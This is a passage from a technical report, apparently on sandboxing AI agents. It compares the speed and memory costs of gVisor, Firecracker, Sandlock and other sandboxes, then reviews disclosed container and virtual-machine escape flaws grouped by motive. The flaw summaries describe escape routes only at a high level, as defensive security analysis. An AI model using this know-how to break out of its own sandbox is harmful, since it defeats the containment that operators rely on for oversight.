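A shortcut can save only the time or memory that the skipped layer was using. Three studies from 2019 and 2020 remain the reference measurements for gVisor and Firecracker. Developers have since replaced some of the tested code, but the studies timed individual operations, which helps to separate overhead inherent in the design from overhead specific to an early version.

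Agache and colleagues compared their own product, Firecracker 0.20.0, with two other virtual machine monitors, QEMU 4.2.0 and an early version of Cloud Hypervisor. They used an Amazon server with 48 cores, 384 gigabytes of memory and Ubuntu 18.04, and published their scripts and data. The other two studies came from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which sells neither Firecracker nor gVisor. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compared gVisor with runc, Docker's default container launcher, on a 16-core machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, Linux 4.4 and Docker 18.09.3. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) compared containers, Firecracker 0.19.1 and a January 2020 release of gVisor with the same program running without a sandbox. The tests ran on a ten-core machine with 64 gigabytes of memory and Linux 5.4.13.

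### Start time

Agache and colleagues measured how long microVMs with one processor and 256 megabytes of memory took to boot, up to when the guest kernel launched its first program. Cloud Hypervisor and a preconfigured Firecracker process both booted about twice as fast as QEMU. When 50 microVMs started at once, 99 percent of the preconfigured Firecracker microVMs booted within 146 milliseconds.

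The guest kernel affected boot time more than the monitor did. Ubuntu's standard kernel added 900 milliseconds, partly because it waited for old devices that Firecracker doesn't emulate. Unpacking a compressed kernel added about 40 milliseconds, and a network interface about 20. The gap between Firecracker and QEMU was only around 50 milliseconds, so booting a standard kernel would add far more time than choosing Firecracker saves.

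Young and colleagues timed how long Docker took to create and remove a whole container. It took 1.014 seconds with runc, 1.117 seconds with gVisor's KVM platform, and 1.181 seconds with gVisor's ptrace platform, an older way of intercepting system calls that Systrap has since replaced as the default. gVisor therefore added 10 to 16 percent to a process that Docker had already made slow.

Sandlock, the lightest sandbox, starts much faster than Docker. Wang and Zheng measured their own system on a six-core AMD workstation with 8 gigabytes of memory and Linux 6.18. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, 5 of which were Sandlock's overhead, and about 44 times as long in Docker. Their comparison table also lists roughly 100 milliseconds for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor, but they describe benchmarks only for Sandlock, Docker and the bare machine.

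These start times can't be ranked against each other because each study timed different steps. Young and colleagues included removal, while the Firecracker boot test left out networking and preparing a software image.

Even 125 milliseconds is too long for Lambda when a customer is waiting, so AWS keeps some microVMs booted in advance. Agache and colleagues size that pool with a standard result from queueing theory:

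average pool size = creations per second × seconds per creation

At 8 microVM creations a second, each taking 0.125 seconds, a pool of one spare microVM is enough. Amazon's training service peaked at 132 new sandboxes a second, which would need about 17 spares. If fetching files added two seconds to each start, it would need about 280. For agents with large software images, fetching files is therefore likely to be a bigger problem than boot time.

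### Memory

Firecracker's process used about 3 megabytes beyond the memory given to the guest. Cloud Hypervisor used 13 and QEMU 131, and these amounts barely changed with the size of the virtual machine. QEMU would roughly double the memory use of a Lambda function with 128 megabytes. For one of Amazon's 8-gigabyte training sandboxes, it would add 1.6 percent, compared with 0.04 percent for Firecracker. The memory saving that justified building a new monitor for small functions is therefore minor for a coding agent. The guest kernel's memory and its separate file cache probably matter more, but these figures exclude both because they are part of the guest's memory.

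Processor time is easier to share than memory. Lambda allocates its microVMs a combined total of up to ten times the resources the server physically has, and Agache and colleagues tested ratios above 20. This works because unrelated customers rarely need the processor at the same moment. As a share of average demand, the gap between peak and average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of unrelated workloads. Sandboxes in one training job often start together and run similar tests, so an operator can't assume Lambda's ratio will carry over.

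gVisor has a different memory cost, which is the time a program takes to obtain more. In a test of 100,000 allocations, Young and colleagues found that gVisor managed about 40 percent of the normal rate. Their absolute figures can't be right as printed. They give 29.3 billion allocations a second for one case, or about twelve in every clock cycle of a 2.4-gigahertz core. The ratio may survive a mistake in the units, but the rates are unusable.

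### System calls and processor time

A program that only does arithmetic runs directly on the processor in all these sandboxes. Agache and colleagues call Firecracker's processor overhead negligible. Sandboxing adds overhead when the program needs something from a kernel.

Young and colleagues isolated that overhead by building three versions of a simple time-of-day system call into gVisor. The Sentry, gVisor's user-space kernel, handled the first version itself. The second also called the host kernel, and the third sent a request to the Gofer, gVisor's file-serving process. The team ran each version 100 million times.

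| How the call was handled | Average time, KVM platform | Compared with runc |
|---|---|---|
| No container | 0.22 microseconds | 0.8 times |
| runc container | 0.29 microseconds | 1 |
| gVisor, in the Sentry | 0.63 microseconds | 2.2 times |
| gVisor, with a host call | 5.96 microseconds | 21 times |
| gVisor, through the Gofer | 45.5 microseconds | 157 times |

No single figure describes how much gVisor slows a program down. The older ptrace platform took 9.23 microseconds even for a system call that never left the Sentry, almost fifteen times as long as KVM took.

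gVisor's *Performance Guide* distinguishes structural costs from implementation costs. Structural costs follow from the design, such as the extra software that each call must pass through and the choice of a safer programming language. Implementation costs come from code that is less polished than Linux's, and better code can remove them. The move away from ptrace cut a large part of the interception cost, but some of it will remain. gVisor (2021) carries an account from the Chinese company Ant, which ran gVisor in production. Ant's engineers concluded that they could make interception cheaper but could not eliminate it.

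### Files

gVisor's worst result was for opening files. Young and colleagues opened and closed the same file 100,000 times. Each open and close took 2.40 microseconds in a runc container and 518 in gVisor when the file was outside the sandbox, 216 times as long. All the files were in memory, so disk access times didn't mask the difference.

Large reads fared much better because each call's fixed overhead was spread over more data. gVisor was close to runc's speed when each read fetched about a megabyte. Loading a Python library involves many small operations, and gVisor usually took two to four times as long as runc to load each of nine popular libraries. An agent that keeps restarting a test suite does a lot of this loading.

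Firecracker, by contrast, handled single reads quickly but slowed down when many were waiting. At the 99th percentile, a single 4-kilobyte read took only 49 microseconds longer than on the physical disk. But the disk could complete more than 340,000 such reads a second under heavy load, while a Firecracker guest managed about 13,000 because the monitor handled them one at a time. Its write speeds were inflated because this version didn't force data onto the disk when a guest requested it, so a crash could have lost writes already reported as saved. That may be acceptable for a disposable agent sandbox but not for a database. Agache and colleagues expected to fix both problems, so neither should be treated as a permanent limitation of microVMs.

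### Network

Young and colleagues downloaded files from a public speed-test site. At 1 megabyte, gVisor was about as fast as runc. At 1 gigabyte, it reached 34 percent of runc's speed with KVM and, for reasons they couldn't explain, 54 percent with ptrace. gVisor's network stack was still changing quickly, and they advised repeating the test later.

Agache and colleagues measured network throughput between a microVM and its host. The host alone reached 44 gigabits a second, Firecracker about 15, and QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor mostly between 19 and 24. Firecracker's throughput was about two-thirds lower than the host's, but it was still more than a 10-gigabit network card can carry, and AWS had not found it a limitation in production. Latency can matter more than throughput for a program that sends many small messages, and Anjali and colleagues found that Firecracker had high network latency.

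### How much of the host kernel still runs

Moving work out of the host kernel adds overhead, but the aim is to expose less of that kernel. To check how much less of it actually runs, Anjali and colleagues ran processor, memory, network and file-writing benchmarks for ten minutes each and recorded every line of the kernel's source code that executed at least once.

| Sandbox | Host-kernel lines executed | Share of 806,318 lines | System calls allowed to the host |
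|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63,163 | 7.83% | All, about 350 |
| Firecracker | 77,392 | 9.59% | 36 |
| Linux container | 90,595 | 11.23% | All except 44 |
| gVisor | 91,161 | 11.31% | 53, or 68 with the host's network stack |

The benchmarks executed more host-kernel code under both Firecracker and gVisor than they did without a sandbox. They executed slightly more under gVisor than in a container, even though gVisor is designed to keep programs away from the host kernel. Some of the extra code is probably KVM, which both products used in this test.

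The line count understates how well gVisor protects compared with a container, because it treats a line that the Sentry reaches with its own carefully chosen arguments the same as one that an attacker reaches with hostile arguments. The benchmarks were also well-behaved programs, whereas a hostile program would look for rarely used system calls. A container permits most of those calls, while the filters around gVisor and Firecracker do not. The last column is therefore closer to what an attacker can request, though even a permitted call can lead into a lot of kernel code.

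The result does weaken a simpler argument for these sandboxes, that a separate kernel leaves the host's kernel mostly idle. Firecracker's designers also claim that their monitor keeps to well-used kernel code, where earlier research had found few bugs. The result supports that claim only partly at best. Much of the additional code that Anjali and colleagues recorded was in functions that ordinary programs also use, but in branches that those programs hadn't taken, and a bug can be in an unusual branch of a common function.

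The experiment used releases from early 2020. gVisor now lets the Sentry open host files directly by default, which changes both the Sentry's filter and the kernel code it reaches, so repeating the experiment might give a different order.

### Why the same sandbox seems free to one user and unusable to another

Suppose a program takes one unit of time without a sandbox and spends a share *f* of it in operations that the sandbox intercepts. If the sandbox makes those operations *s* times slower and leaves everything else alone, the new running time is:

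(1 − f) + f × s = 1 + f × (s − 1)

The added time is therefore f × (s − 1). With a slowdown of 3, a program that spends 2 percent of its time in intercepted operations takes 4 percent longer:

0.02 × (3 − 1) = 0.04

A program that spends 40 percent of its time there takes 80 percent longer:

0.40 × (3 − 1) = 0.80

Both users have the same sandbox and the same slowdown per operation, but one may never notice the slowdown, while the other may switch the sandbox off.

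Multiplying a program's system call rate by the extra time per call gives an estimate of its slowdown. Most of Ant's applications made fewer than 200,000 system calls a second. In Young and colleagues' timings, a call that stays in the Sentry takes 0.34 microseconds longer than in runc, so 200,000 calls a second would add about 7 percent to the running time. If every call also needed the host, the extra 5.67 microseconds per call would more than double the running time. If every call went through the Gofer, the program would take ten times as long. These estimates are rough because they combine Ant's call rates with timings from a different machine.

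Ant's production results fit the low end of the measured overheads. According to gVisor (2021), one group, a quarter of the applications, had an overhead below 3 percent, and some that the engineers had specially optimised ran faster under gVisor than under runc. Ant had tuned gVisor for its own programs, so a new user shouldn't expect the same result immediately.

A personal blog post, *A tour of the gVisor front*, reports slowdowns across the whole range. In gVisor, computing SHA-256 checksums took 1.41 times as long, and serving web pages with Nginx took 5.79 times as long. A Redis test that does little except send tiny messages to a database took 10.61 times as long, even with the faster host network stack. One blogger's benchmark is weaker evidence than the university studies, but the formula can explain the spread. If intercepted operations were about ten times slower in every case,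 the checksum program would have spent only about 4 percent of its time in them, and the web server about half.

The same reasoning applies to nested virtualization. One exit from an inner virtual machine can cause 1 + *k* exits to the outermost hypervisor, where *k* is the number of instructions in the middle hypervisor that cause exits of their own. If each exit takes 2 microseconds and *k* is 10, for example, a program that causes 100 exits a second would lose 0.02 percent of its time in an ordinary virtual machine and 0.22 percent in a nested one. At 5,000 exits a second, the losses would be 1 percent and 11 percent. Optimisations such as those in Turtles lower these losses, so the penalty depends heavily on the hypervisor as well as the program.

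The overhead for GPU work should vary in a similar way under gVisor, which intercepts requests to the driver but not most of the data. If GPU setup involves two seconds of intercepted requests and gVisor makes them take three times as long, it adds four seconds. That is 0.1 percent of an hour-long calculation but 40 percent of a ten-second test. These figures are predictions from the formula, not benchmark results, but they suggest that the overhead would matter most for agents that write and time many short GPU programs.

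### What this means for agents

Agents spend much of their time waiting for a model, and sandboxing doesn't lengthen that wait if the model runs outside the sandbox. In Amazon's traces, work inside the sandbox took up only 9 to 26 percent of each attempt. If all of that work took three times as long, attempts would take 18 to 52 percent longer. If only intercepted operations slowed down that much, and they made up a tenth of the work, attempts would take about 2 to 5 percent longer.

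The 2026 healthcare system described in *Caging the Agents* is a favourable case for gVisor, because gVisor added only a few milliseconds to each new connection, at most 1 percent of the model's response time. Sequential file reads were about 20 to 40 percent slower. This is not directly comparable with the 216-fold slowdown for opening files in 2019, because reading a file in sequence spreads the overhead of each call over more data. These approximate figures come from the system's own designer. They support using gVisor for agents that mostly call web services, but not for agents that compile large projects.

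Sandlock's results depend on which rules the user chooses. Wang and Zheng ran the Redis database under Sandlock's default fixed rules, and it handled 75,200 write requests a second, compared with 75,500 on the bare machine. That difference is too small to distinguish from normal variation. Redis in Docker reached about 76 percent of the bare machine's throughput.

In that test, Sandlock's supervisor helped the database open its network port but didn't handle each message. It must handle each one when the user restricts traffic by host name or web address. A small message and its reply then took 55 microseconds instead of 20, compared with 19 in Docker. The added delay wouldn't matter for an agent calling a model, but it could for a program exchanging thousands of messages with a local database. The "bare-metal" result therefore applies to Sandlock's simpler policies, not to the detailed network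 rules that distinguish it from other sandboxes.

Ghosh says he has not benchmarked Tracekit Box's boot time, proxy speed, or the overhead of running commands and signing each decision. His 13 end-to-end checks took 28.47 seconds, but several include deliberate waits. Subtracting the time for the individual checks leaves just under 6 seconds for everything else, including downloading the software image and booting. Starting and completing a simple approved command took 0.06 seconds. These figures show that the design isn't hopelessly slow, but they are too limited to compare it with another sandbox.

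SideKernel has no speed measurements either, but in the survey by Prasakis, four of 33 current and former sandbox users complained that the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine. Eight had trouble with networking, and eight disliked having to set up their tools again. Seven said that sharing files was "hard or slow", which may include a few more complaints about speed. The sample is small and informal, but it suggests that ease of use might matter more than speed in getting a single developer on a laptop to use a sandbox.

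### Gains from shortcuts

The formula also gives the most a shortcut can save. Removing the slowdown completely would save the first program in the worked example 4 of 104 units of time, or 3.8 percent, and the second 80 of 180, or 44 percent. An operator who hasn't measured how a workload spends its time may open a path to the host kernel for a gain too small to notice.

The table pairs several changes with their measured gains. Not all of them weaken isolation.

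| Change | Before | After | Effect on protection | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor: keep files in the Sentry's memory | 518 microseconds to open and close a file | 28.4 microseconds | No new route to the host | Young and colleagues |
| gVisor: use the host's network stack | Redis test 12.40 times slower than normal | 10.61 times slower | Exposes the host's connection-handling code | *A tour of the gVisor front* |
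| Sandlock: let the kernel check network rules alone | 55 microseconds per exchange | About 20 microseconds | Rules can cover ports but not host names or web addresses | Wang and Zheng |
| Firecracker: replace Ubuntu's kernel with a minimal one | About 900 milliseconds of extra boot time | None of that delay | Less guest code and fewer drivers | Agache and colleagues |

gVisor gained the most from handling file operations inside the sandbox, without involving the Gofer or the host. Python libraries also loaded 40 to 70 percent faster this way. gVisor's newer option of mapping a read-only image file into the Sentry's memory uses the same idea. Switching to the host's network stack exposed more of the host and cut the Redis test's running time by only 14 percent, because most of the test's slowdown came from intercepting system calls, which still happens with the host's stack. A long download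 might gain more, since gVisor's own network stack performed badly in 2019.

Direct file access, or directfs, lies between these cases because it removes the trip to the Gofer, but the Sentry still has to call the host. In the 2019 timings, a call through the Gofer took 45.5 microseconds and a host call took 5.96, so removing the trip would have cut that call's time by up to 87 percent. The real saving was probably smaller, because gVisor had changed its file protocol before it introduced directfs. The saving could still make an otherwise unusable program usable if it opens thousands of small files, but a program that reads one large file would gain little.

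These tests give only an upper limit on how much vhost, which moves a virtual network card's work into the host kernel, could speed up transfers. Firecracker received a single stream at 15.6 gigabits a second and the host alone reached 44.1, so no improvement to the virtual card could have made that transfer more than 2.8 times faster. A sandbox whose traffic goes out through a 10-gigabit card would gain no bandwidth, though vhost might still reduce delay and processor use.

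Passthrough can recover more performance, and Agache and colleagues accept that Firecracker's virtual devices can't match its near-native speed, which AWS's standard virtual machines already had. They rejected it for Lambda because, in 2020, the hardware couldn't serve thousands of short-lived virtual machines at once. SR-IOV lets more guests share a card, but the benefit still depends on how much of its time the workload spends on the network. An agent that waits several seconds for a model would save very little time even with a perfect network card.

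### The price of side-channel defences

Published comparisons can hide the cost of closing side channels. Agache and colleagues turned off simultaneous multithreading on their test server. They did so for the bare machine as well as for Firecracker, so the comparison between the two leaves out what the defence itself costs. If multithreading would have let a server do 25 percent more work, turning it off loses 20 percent of the capacity:

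1 − 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.20

The 25 percent is an assumption, and the actual gain varies with the workload. AWS considers the defence necessary for Lambda, where different customers' code runs on the same machine. Its previous system left multithreading on and addressed the same threats by tying each virtual machine to particular cores. Turning multithreading off changed the timing of some programs, which exposed minor bugs in Amazon's own software and in a widely used web library.

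Turning off the merging of identical memory pages also reduces capacity. If 100 microVMs each held the same 50 megabytes of data, merging could save nearly 5 gigabytes, or about 1.3 percent of the memory on the server that Agache and colleagues used. The loss would be larger if the guests had more data in common.

Other defences add a little time to each system call. Linux can switch page tables whenever a program enters or leaves the kernel, which prevents the Meltdown processor flaw from revealing kernel memory. Ant's engineers found that gVisor's KVM platform made similar switches for other reasons, and counted them among the main causes of its overhead. These switches barely slow programs that make few system calls, but turning off multithreading can reduce a server's capacity even when its programs make none.

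## The vulnerability record of the lower layers

Benchmarks can measure the time a shortcut saves, but nothing comparable measures the protection it removes. The closest evidence is the record of flaws in processors, kernels and hypervisors, most of which are listed in the public CVE catalogue. Each is a case report establishing that a particular feature could open a particular boundary, and the feature's history often explains why the feature was there.

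### Fast paths in the hypervisor and host kernel

In July 2016 the developers of Xen, another hypervisor, disclosed CVE-2016-6258, a flaw in a performance shortcut. Some Xen guests have to ask the hypervisor to change their page tables, and Xen normally checks each change in full. The shortcut skipped the full check for changes the developers considered harmless, such as resetting the mark that records whether a program has used a page. They had counted too many changes as harmless, and a guest could exploit the mistake to take over the host. The fix kept the shortcut but allowed fewer changes to use it.

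Zhang (2019) reported in *CVE-2019-14835* that Peter Pi of Tencent's Blade Team had found a way for a guest to take over the host through vhost, which moves a virtual network card's work into the host kernel. The bug had been in Linux since version 2.6.34, released in 2010, but a guest could use it only during live migration, when an operator moves a running virtual machine to another server. During migration, vhost lists the changed memory pages for the monitor in a fixed-size block of kernel memory. It didn't check that the list fitted, so a malicious guest could make it run past the end of the block.

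According to Red Hat's *VHOST-NET GUEST TO HOST ESCAPE*, installing the corrected kernel had no noticeable effect on speed, whereas turning vhost off would slow networking. Operators could also stop migrating guests, which would matter little in a service whose sandboxes last only minutes. The flaw therefore needed both vhost, which was built for speed, and migration, which was built for the operator's convenience. Vhost made the consequences much worse, though, because it put the mistake in the host kernel instead of in a confined monitor. Neither Zhang nor Red Hat reported any attacks, but Red Hat warned that operators had no reliable way to detect a successful one.

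The best-documented link between a change made for speed and an escape is in KVM's code for ARM processors. A network card announces new packets with an interrupt, and KVM must work out which virtual processor should receive it. Upton (2024), in *KVM*, a set of proposed changes, explained that this code handled requests one at a time, which slowed virtual machines with busy network cards. Hardware that delivers interrupts directly to guests would solve the problem, but large servers were still shipping without it. In February 2024 Upton asked to keep the speed changes separate from a general cleanup because he expected each to bring "their own respective piles of bugs". That April he gave each emulated interrupt controller its own cache of translations, and in a follow-up change he used these caches so that interrupts no longer had to wait for the lock on a single global cache.

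Two years later, Hyunwoo Kim published an escape called ITScape, or CVE-2026-46316. *ITScape* dates the affected code from the commit that added the new cache, on 25 April 2024, to a fix on 5 June 2026. Badly timed operations could make the kernel use memory it had already released, a bug called use-after-free. The CyberSec Guru's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)* places the bug in the function that clears the cache.

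To exploit the bug, an attacker needs control of the guest kernel, which customers who rent a virtual machine usually have. Kim published a demonstration built on Linux's test programs and withheld a version suited to real attacks. The bug was in KVM, so replacing QEMU with a smaller monitor would not have fixed it.

### The file cache that containers share

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in a Linux service that lets programs ask the kernel to encrypt data, became public on 29 April 2026. According to Pico, in *CVE-2026-31431*, a 2017 optimisation let this service write its output over its input instead of into a separate copy. The change also gave ordinary programs a way to write into the kernel's page cache.

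CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) explains that any user could change four chosen bytes in the cached copy of any file they could read, which was enough to gain administrator rights. The file on disk didn't change, so programs that check files for tampering could miss the attack.

Containers share cached files, so a change made from one container can affect another, and CERT/CC warns that attackers may be able to use the flaw to escape a container. An optimisation created the bug, and the cache, which is also shared for speed, carried its effects between containers. The fix reversed only the optimisation, so the service makes a separate copy again.

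CERT/CC told operators who couldn't patch immediately to turn the service off or use a filter to block the type of socket that programs use to reach it. A seccomp filter can do this because the socket type is passed as a number in a register. Pico, writing for the agent platform AgentLair, notes that common encryption software doesn't use the service by default, so most containers had access to a dangerous feature they didn't need. AgentLair itself separated customers with containers and was still installing the patch at the time.

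Virtual machines gave better protection. CERT/CC says the flaw can't directly break out of one, although it can give an attacker root access inside the guest, which ITScape requires. gVisor should also block the flaw, because a sandboxed program's request goes to the Sentry instead of the host's encryption code, but neither CERT/CC nor Pico reports testing this. A service with a shared kernel and no system-call filter, like the Amazon training service that Yan and colleagues described, would have to patch quickly or turn off the encryption service on every host.

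### Leaks through the processor

Processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and starting them early. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that recover protected data from the traces these early instructions leave in the caches. In 2019 researchers disclosed more leaks from buffers inside Intel processors. Software and microcode updates blocked the known attacks or made them harder, but also reduced speed.

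VMScape, published in September 2025 as CVE-2025-40300, exploits the branch predictor, the part of the processor that guesses which way a program will go. Its discoverers at ETH Zurich found that the predictor in every AMD Zen processor fails to distinguish a guest from the host (quoted in Openwall, 2025). SecurityWeek's *VMScape* adds that some older Intel processors are also vulnerable. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-40300* (2025), earlier defences protected the host kernel but did not fully isolate the guest from a monitor such as QEMU, which runs as an ordinary program. A guest could influence the processor's guesses while QEMU was running and so learn what was in QEMU's memory.

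OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that data leaked at 32 bytes a second and that extracting disk encryption keys took about 18 minutes. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so most of that time probably went into finding it. At the same rate, a terabyte of model weights would take about 1,000 years to copy, so the main danger is to passwords and keys in the monitor's memory.

Linux now clears the predictor's state when the processor switches from a guest to the monitor. Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* says the patch has little effect on performance. Intel (2025) said its existing defences could deal with the problem and its engineers were helping Linux apply them to monitors. Kaspersky considers a real attack on modern servers unlikely because AMD and Intel processors can encrypt a virtual machine's secrets, but the encryption helps only operators who use it.

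### Nested virtualization

Nested virtualization is a feature customers ask for, not a shortcut, but its code gives a hostile guest more of the provider's hypervisor to attack.

Wilhelm (2021), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, examined KVM's nested virtualization for AMD processors, which was on by default. He chose the AMD version because he had already found bugs in the Intel one and AMD was gaining server market share. Wilhelm found that KVM checked settings in the guest's memory before copying them, so the guest could change them after the check. He used this flaw, CVE-2021-29657, to build what he believed was the first publicly described escape from a KVM guest that needed no bug in QEMU or a similar program.

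The mistake became exploitable only when a change in October 2020 made KVM allocate and release memory for nested guests on demand. Until then, KVM had kept that memory permanently available. The change presumably saved memory on virtual machines that never used nesting, so efficiency contributed to this case too.

Developers fixed the flaw in March 2021. Wilhelm thought most real servers had never run the affected versions. But Red Hat's *CVE-2021-29657* lists the real-time kernel of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 as affected, probably because vendors copy new features into older kernels. Red Hat's temporary remedy was to turn off nested virtualization.

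Red Hat's *CVE-2021-3656* describes another flaw in the same AMD code. KVM failed to validate a setting that a guest supplied for its nested guest, so the nested guest could read and write the host's memory. Red Hat had nested virtualization off by default up to version 8.4, so customers on those versions were exposed only if they had turned it on.

Three more flaws appeared in 2026 in KVM's shadow paging, the code that combines a nested guest's page tables into a form the hardware can use. In March two Amazon engineers reported one that could corrupt the host kernel's memory. They found it by fuzzing, or running software on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Obenour (2026) asked in *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free* whether the discovery came from Amazon's work to enable nested virtualization on AWS.

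In July Kim disclosed Januscape, CVE-2026-53359, which had gone unnoticed for about 16 years, according to The Hacker News (2026). Kim's public demonstration crashes the host. He said he also had a private exploit that takes over the host and had used it in kvmCTF, Google's competition for finding KVM flaws. The attacker needs privileged access inside the guest, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359*.

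Zapscape, CVE-2026-64561, followed in August. In *Zapscape*, Kim traces it to a July 2020 change and says that it is in the same code as Januscape but has a different cause. On Intel processors, it also requires the host to offer the guest a particular combination of page-table formats. Red Hat (2026) links to an advisory of 4 August and records a public demonstration two days later. The demonstration ran on an emulated AMD processor and wasn't ready for use against a cloud provider, but Kim wrote that adapting it would not be difficult. The Hacker News reported that a fix was available and advised operators who offer nesting to untrusted guests to install it.

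Zapscape can also let an ordinary user on the host gain root access. Some Linux distributions, including Red Hat's, let any user open KVM's control device, which is enough to reach the flaw. Giving a container access to that device so it can start microVMs may therefore expose the host to code in the container.

Nesting protects a tenant's sandboxes from one another, but these flaws mean it also adds some risk for the provider's other customers.

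### GPU setup and graphics drivers

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs on the host with high privileges and makes the host's GPU and driver files available to containers. *A critical flaw in Nvidia's toolkit allows AI container escapes* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that the security company Wiz found a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that could give an attacker root access to the host. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

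Wiz had found another escape in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, in September 2024. NVIDIA fixed both flaws in new versions, but its first fix for the 2024 flaw was incomplete, so it had to issue a second. Both attacks relied on a malicious software image, so services that run images supplied by customers or built by agents were most at risk.

The pursuit of speed only partly explains these flaws. Operators want direct GPU access because it is fast, but the faulty code was meant to make that access easier to set up. Simpler setup code could have given the container the same GPU performance.

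Flaws in AMD's graphics driver, including CVE-2019-5183, were disclosed in January 2020. VMware Workstation sped up a guest's graphics by passing its work to the host's GPU driver, so a malformed graphics program in the guest could corrupt memory in that driver and let the attacker run code on the host. AMD fixed the driver. gVisor's GPU forwarding similarly depends on the host's driver.

### Flaws with little connection to speed

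VENOM (CVE-2015-3456), disclosed in May 2015, was a flaw in QEMU's emulated floppy-disk controller. A guest could overflow one of the controller's buffers and possibly run code in the QEMU process. QEMU included the controller for compatibility with old operating systems, but it was also present in many virtual machines that didn't need it. Firecracker does not emulate a floppy drive. Nobody had reported attacks when VENOM became public, and the fix was a check on the buffer's limits.

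In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, disclosed three flaws that attackers were already exploiting. CVE-2025-22224 was in a communication channel between guests and the host, and CVE-2025-22226 was in the feature that shares folders with a guest. An attacker with administrator rights in the guest could use these two flaws to run code in VMware's process on the host and read that process's memory. The attacker could then use CVE-2025-22225 to get from that process into the hypervisor's kernel. Broadcom released patches but no workaround. Both guest features existed mainly for convenience, although VMware had also promoted the communication channel as fast.

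Security features can introduce flaws too. OSV's *CVE-2021-4093* (2022) describes one in KVM's support for encrypted virtual machines on AMD processors. The encryption protects a guest's data from the host, but the flaw let a guest using it read and write out of bounds in the host kernel's memory, which could crash the host or possibly allow an escape.

Sandboxes built to be small have had security advisories too. Firecracker's CVE-2019-18960, disclosed in December 2019, was a buffer overflow in its vsock device that Rust had not prevented. A guest could crash the monitor and perhaps run code in it, but an attacker would still have had to get past the jailer. In gVisor, a mistake in how the Sentry handled shared memory (CVE-2018-19333) let a program overwrite the memory of root processes inside the sandbox, but not escape it.

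Wilhelm wrote in 2021 that most disclosed flaws in KVM systems, and every public exploit until his own, had affected QEMU and its virtual devices. This counts in favour of some performance-oriented designs, because passthrough and small monitors remove emulated devices. Flaws in KVM itself were rarer, but Wilhelm also pointed out that no outer sandbox can contain them.

### Cases by motive

The table groups the flaws by the main reason for the feature or change that exposed them. It counts the processor leaks of 2018 and 2019 as one case and the three VMware flaws as another.

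| Motive | Flaw | Published | Where it was | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | CVE-2016-6258 | July 2016 | Xen | Skipped page-table checks |
| Speed | Spectre, Meltdown and later leaks | 2018–2019 | Processor | Early execution and shared hardware state |
| Speed | CVE-2019-14835 | September 2019 | Host kernel | vhost, during live migration |
| Speed | CVE-2019-5183 and related flaws | January 2020 | Host GPU driver | Faster graphics for guests |
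| Speed | VMScape | September 2025 | Processor | Shared branch predictor |
| Speed | Copy Fail | April 2026 | Host kernel | In-place encryption and the shared file cache |
| Speed | ITScape | June 2026 | KVM | Cache of interrupt translations |
| Partly speed | CVE-2021-29657 | 2021 | KVM | Nested virtualization with on-demand memory |
| Partly speed | CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | NVIDIA toolkit | GPU setup for containers |
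| Partly speed | CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | NVIDIA toolkit | GPU setup for containers |
| Compatibility or convenience | VENOM | May 2015 | QEMU | Emulated floppy drive |
| Compatibility or convenience | CVE-2018-19333 | November 2018 | gVisor's Sentry | Shared-memory calls |
| Compatibility or convenience | CVE-2019-18960 | December 2019 | Firecracker | vsock |
| Compatibility or convenience | CVE-2021-3656 | 2021 | KVM | Nested virtualization |
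| Compatibility or convenience | VMware flaws | March 2025 | Monitor and hypervisor | Communication channel and shared folders |
| Compatibility or convenience | Amazon engineers' KVM flaw | March 2026 | KVM | Nested virtualization |
| Compatibility or convenience | Januscape | July 2026 | KVM | Shadow paging |
| Compatibility or convenience | Zapscape | August 2026 | KVM | Nested virtualization |
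| Security | CVE-2021-4093 | February 2022 | KVM | Encrypted virtual machines |

Seven of the 19 cases (37 percent) clearly support the claim that shortcuts weaken isolation. Adding the three partial cases brings the total to 10 (53 percent). KVM arguably combines page tables partly to make nested guests fast enough to use. If so, the three shadow-paging flaws are also partly about speed, and the total rises to 13 (68 percent).

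No single percentage is therefore very meaningful. The list also isn't a random sample, since it includes several cases because they seemed likely to involve speed. The individual histories are better evidence. The Xen flaw, Copy Fail and ITScape can each be traced to an optimisation. With vhost, the vulnerable code was in the host kernel for speed, but the bug itself was an ordinary missing check.

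The fixes also rarely forced operators to give up the performance gain. Xen kept its fast path, vhost stayed in the kernel, and Linux kept the shared file cache. Copy Fail is the clearest exception, because its fix undid the optimisation.

### What counting flaws can't measure

The number of known flaws depends partly on where people look. Kim found three of the table's five flaws from 2026, and The CyberSec Guru notes that he had also published another Linux flaw, Dirty Frag, in May. Google's competition rewards work on KVM, and Amazon's engineers were fuzzing the code that Kim later attacked. Better tools also raise the count. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) says that Copy Fail's discoverers used AI-assisted analysis.

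Suppose a component contains N flaws and researchers find each one with probability s. The expected number they disclose is:

D = N × s

A heavily studied component with 20 flaws and s = 0.5 would produce 10 disclosures, while a neglected one with 40 flaws and s = 0.05 would produce only two. These numbers are invented, but the same problem affects any comparison between QEMU and a newer monitor. Firecracker's short list of advisories may reflect its small codebase and safer language, but also less attention from researchers.

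CVE counts also depend on how people assign the numbers. Since February 2024, the Linux kernel's developers have given numbers to a very wide range of fixes, including many with no known exploit, so a rise in Linux's count since then doesn't mean the kernel became less secure. An incomplete fix can also add a number, as it did for NVIDIA's toolkit.

A flaw is dangerous even before anyone publishes it. On 1 January 2025, current Linux kernels already contained the bugs behind Copy Fail, ITScape, Januscape and Zapscape, but none of these bugs was in the public record.

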